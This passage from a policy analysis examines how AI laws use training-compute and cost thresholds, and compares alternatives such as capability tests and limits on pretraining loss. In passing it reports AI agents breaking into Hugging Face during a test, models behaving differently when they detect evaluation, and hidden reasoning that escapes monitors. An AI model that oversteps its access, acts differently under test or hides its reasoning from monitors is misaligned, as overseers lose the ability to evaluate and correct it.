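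By then, US rules were only one of the limits on China's supply. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026, after Beijing began granting import licences case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of the chips the companies were allowed to buy had to stay outside the mainland. In November Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China, although it had US approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security concerns were changing the company's market. A Chinese developer's training costs therefore can't show whether a shortage of Nvidia chips in late 2026 is due to US rules, Chinese rules or Nvidia's own decision.

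## Laws that use training compute or cost as a threshold

The European Union, California and New York use training compute to decide which AI models need extra safety measures. Two earlier bills also set a minimum training cost. Both kinds of threshold rest on the assumption that powerful models take a lot of computation to train. Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure has made that assumption harder to defend.

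### Why legislators chose compute

Legislators want to identify powerful models before release, when nobody outside the company has used them. Before a training run starts, the developer knows roughly how much computation it will take. Epoch AI, in an article written with Google DeepMind's AI policy newsletter, adds that auditors can check the amount afterwards and compare it across companies.

Capability has also risen with training compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) notes that training compute grew at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025, and so did the length of the tasks that AI models could complete. Algorithms improved over the same years, so the growth in compute doesn't explain all of the gain in capability.

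*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold would have to notify the regulator and evaluate the model, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needs.

The link between training compute and capability was stronger when the EU drafted its law. Pretraining then made up 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI. Reinforcement learning has since produced large gains from little computation. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a science test where GPT-4o had scored 48%, probably with less than 10% more training compute. A law that adds up operations counts those used for reinforcement learning the same as any others.

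### The three laws

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and then has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also impose these obligations on a model below the threshold, based on its benchmark scores, number of users and other criteria.

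California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer and must publish a report when releasing one. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliated companies, must also publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks.

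New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's approach and uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of the American one, and several models discussed earlier fall near or between the two. The figures below are for pretraining, except those for the last two models.

| Model | Estimated training compute, FLOP | Over 10^25 | Over 10^26 |
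|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | no | no |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | no | no |
| LongCat-2.0 | 1.0 × 10^25 | borderline | no |
| Kimi K3 | 1–3 × 10^25 | probably | no |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.6 × 10^25 | yes | no |
| Claude Opus 4.x (Nesov's guess) | 7 × 10^25 | yes | no |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | yes | yes |

DeepSeek-V3, the base of the model that set off Nvidia's record loss in market value, is below both the EU and California thresholds. The European Commission could still designate it, but California has no comparable procedure for adding a single model.

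### Cost tests in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used the same two thresholds and applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. New York's governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that replaced the cost tests with the revenue test.

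Both bills priced the computation at market rates for cloud computing when training began, regardless of what the developer paid. This avoids the argument over how long an owned chip lasts but leaves many others open. At $2 per GPU-hour and 35% utilisation, 10^26 operations cost about $160 million in 16-bit arithmetic and about $105 million in 8-bit. A slightly lower hourly price would have put the 8-bit run below the cost threshold.

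New York's version specified "published" prices, which are usually much higher than what large developers pay. The 16-bit run would have cost about $320 million at Lambda's October 2026 list prices and about $550 million at Amazon's. At those prices, any run over 10^26 operations would easily have met the cost test, so the test would have been nearly redundant.

One advantage of a cost test is that $100 million buys more operations as chips get cheaper, so the compute threshold rises without a new law. That spares small companies, but it also exempts models as powerful as the ones the law once covered. Newsom similarly objected in his veto message that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security while smaller ones became just as dangerous.

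### Fine-tuning, distillation and experiments

California's SB 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes together with the compute used to train the original model. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by splitting one model's training into stages.

Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model counts as a new provider only if its changes took more than a third of the original training compute. R1's additional training took about 5% of the combined GPU-hours for V3 and R1, so another company that turned V3 into R1 would have been well below that threshold. SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a separate covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

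Distillation is harder to fit into a compute count. Epoch AI observes that policies typically count the compute used to train the student model but not the teacher. In an early example, a student model kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. SB 53 has no rule for distilled models.

The EU does count the compute used to generate synthetic data, but that adds little. On the assumptions used earlier, generating the 26 billion tokens that MiniMax might have collected from Claude would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP with a model of 450 billion active parameters, or about 0.2% of the EU's threshold.

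The June 2025 version of RAISE covered distilled models, meaning smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs, if their own final training run cost more than $5 million. V3's cost would have been just above that threshold. But the frontier model also had to meet the 10^26 compute threshold. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 don't, so RAISE would not have covered models distilled from them either.

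None of these laws clearly counts experiments toward its threshold. SB 53 lists the original run and later changes to the model, and the June 2025 RAISE Act counted only the cost of the final run. The EU's explanatory text includes activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", such as synthetic data generation, but doesn't mention failed or exploratory runs. Epoch AI found that final runs took only a minority of R&D compute spending at all three companies it examined, so the laws may leave out most of a developer's research computing.

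### A frontier model below the threshold

Suppose Anthropic releases a model that advances the frontier but took only 8 × 10^25 operations to train. Under SB 53, Anthropic's status depends on whether it has trained, or started training, another model with more than 10^26 operations. If it has, it remains a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one. Nesov suspects it trained Mythos and Fable above that threshold.

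But the smaller model would still not be a frontier model. SB 53 requires a safety framework for the developer's frontier models and a report for each new frontier model, so Anthropic would have no duty to publish either for this one, though it could do so voluntarily. A developer that never exceeded 10^26 operations would have no duties under the law, even with billions in revenue. Kaplan expects that a company could stay at the frontier this way.

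Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the training-compute threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOPs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The company argued for this while promoting a wider policy framework, which Constantin's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (2026) describes. McCandlish thinks the change would affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes its training is more efficient.

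McCandlish also argued that the 10^26 threshold had left the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents during a cybersecurity test outside regulation. SB 53's reporting rules may also have excluded it, because developers must report loss of control only if it causes death or injury, although they must also report some kinds of deception by a model.

The investor David Sacks opposes the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In October 2026 he warned that an Anthropic-written bill using it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A training run of that size costs about $16 million at $2 per GPU-hour, which a well-funded start-up can afford. A revenue test like California's would exempt most start-ups, whatever the compute threshold.

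### A fixed threshold also catches more models

Forecasts of how many models will cross each threshold support Sacks's worry. Kumar and Manning published their projections in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* in April 2025. Epoch AI followed a month later with *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, which has three scenarios for investment and the number of developers.

| Projection | Threshold | Date | Models above it |
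|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | end of 2028 | 103–306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | end of 2028 | 45–148 |
| Epoch AI, conservative | 10^26 | 2027; 2030 | about 10; 61 |
| Epoch AI, median | 10^26 | 2027; 2030 | about 30; 235 |
| Epoch AI, aggressive | 10^26 | 2027; 2030 | about 80; 528 |

Epoch AI counts V3 and R1 as one model because they share a pretraining run. A regulator that counted every released version separately would arrive at more models.

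Nobody can check the projections properly while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep their totals secret, but for 10^26 FLOP the conservative scenario now looks closer to the truth than the aggressive one. The median scenario assumed that the largest run would grow 4.6-fold a year. From Grok 4 in July 2025, that would mean a run of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next big run, which won't start until January, is less than half that. The projections for 10^25 FLOP are better supported, since even a food delivery company has now trained a model of about that size.

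Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Someone would have to know the size of the largest run to apply the rule, and it would not cover efficient models like V3.

A threshold can't both keep the number of regulated models steady and catch every model above a given level of ability, because the first requires raising it as developers buy more chips and the second requires lowering it as algorithms improve. If algorithms improve three- to sixfold a year, a model that needed 10^26 operations when California adopted SB 53 in September 2025 would need only about 1.2 × 10^25 to 2.7 × 10^25 by December 2026. This is a reasonable argument for Anthropic's proposal, but it also means a threshold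 of 10^25 would soon be out of date.

The EU can adjust its threshold without passing a new law, and its AI Act lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

### Monitoring large computing clusters

Some proposals for an international agreement to slow AI development also depend on compute. Inspectors would monitor only the large clusters needed to train dangerous models. One such proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public, on the assumption that exploiting them would require a monitored cluster.

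In the thread that backslashN started, the disclosure looked like "really bad news" for this approach. At 35% utilisation, performing 10^26 operations requires about 37,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 9,000 for a year. A tenth of that compute requires about 900 H100s for a year, fewer than half as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3. Another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier than Plan A's designers had assumed, and that a pause therefore couldn't last as long.

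Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that new methods have since cut that to a third. If so, matching Fable 5 would still take 10^26 operations, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more.

This reply is sound for now, although both of Nesov's numbers are guesses. It gives inspectors time but not a lasting solution. If the requirement for matching Fable 5 kept falling sixfold a year, it would drop from 10^26 to 10^25 in about 15 months. Inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together use less than half of the world's computing power.

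Limiting compute would not necessarily stop algorithms from improving. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates the compute used to develop each of the pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could still have been developed if compute had been capped at the amount used to train GPT-2. FlashAttention, a widely used method of speeding up attention, took only about 6 × 10^20 operations to develop. Monitoring can still delay the large training runs that use such innovations.

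### Testing the model or the developer

Legislators could measure capability directly. Kaplan favours a combined index of benchmark scores taken once all training is complete, along with measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research and tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. Third-party evaluators working inside the companies would check the results, including those for unreleased models.

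Such tests would catch an efficient model that a compute threshold misses, but only once the model exists. Results also depend on the test setup. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's o3 does significantly better when it can use tools, so a law would have to specify which tools testers allow. Models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

Another option is to regulate developers rather than models, so that a company couldn't avoid the rules by training efficiently. California's revenue test partly does this, but it applies only to companies that have trained a frontier model. Revenue alone would be a poor test, because a capable developer may not have many customers yet. MiniMax had revenue of $53 million in the first nine months of 2025, far below California's $500 million threshold.

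R&D compute would be a better measure of a developer's effort, though companies would have to disclose it. Anthropic has proposed publishing how developers divide their compute, how much of their research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents. A regulator could use these measures to decide which companies to watch, but not to identify which models are dangerous.

### A limit on pretraining loss

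OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by how well they predict text. The usual measure, log-perplexity, is the same thing as pretraining loss:

log-perplexity = −(sum of the log probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens) ÷ number of tokens

Better algorithms, better data and more compute all lower a model's pretraining loss, so a threshold based on loss would reflect progress that a count of operations does not. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins.

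Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He expects new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

OpenAI is close to that range. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. OpenAI's best internal model was at 0.732 in November. At the recent pace, a successor would reach 0.70 two and a half months later and 0.68 after four months.

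Companies are hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose the log probabilities for a passage add up to −900. A model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens scores 0.90 per token, while one that splits it into 1,300 scores 0.69, although both predict the passage equally well. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which makes its models look closer to any limit. Dividing by the number of characters would fix this if companies also tested their models on the same text, but each currently uses its own.

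Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. One objection is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. A minimum loss of 0.89 would have allowed o3 but blocked the less capable GPT-4.5, which has a loss of 0.876.

Kaplan also thinks developers could make their loss look worse with almost no downside, as 机器之心 explains. For example, they could change how they finish pretraining and recover the lost ability later through reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low loss, whereas making a capability score look worse would mean selling a weaker product or lying about it.

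Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining could make models less safe. It could push developers towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which can amplify bad behaviour if the tasks reward it by mistake. Anthropic scored four recent Claude models for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

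Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan calls the result preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested, and that may be why it behaved better. OpenAI worries about the opposite risk, that stronger pretraining lets models do more reasoning without writing it down, so people can't monitor it. Kaplan accepts that this happens but expects the monitoring models to improve too.

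Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, share several of these doubts but still support a limit. In their extreme example of gaming the limit, a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be very capable. Auditors would probably notice that, but might miss subtler tricks.

They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods while a limit is in force, without using them in larger models. Those companies could then advance very quickly if the limit ended or someone broke it. They also worry that other developers could steal the methods. For both reasons, they would limit research on pretraining algorithms as well, which no compute or cost threshold does.
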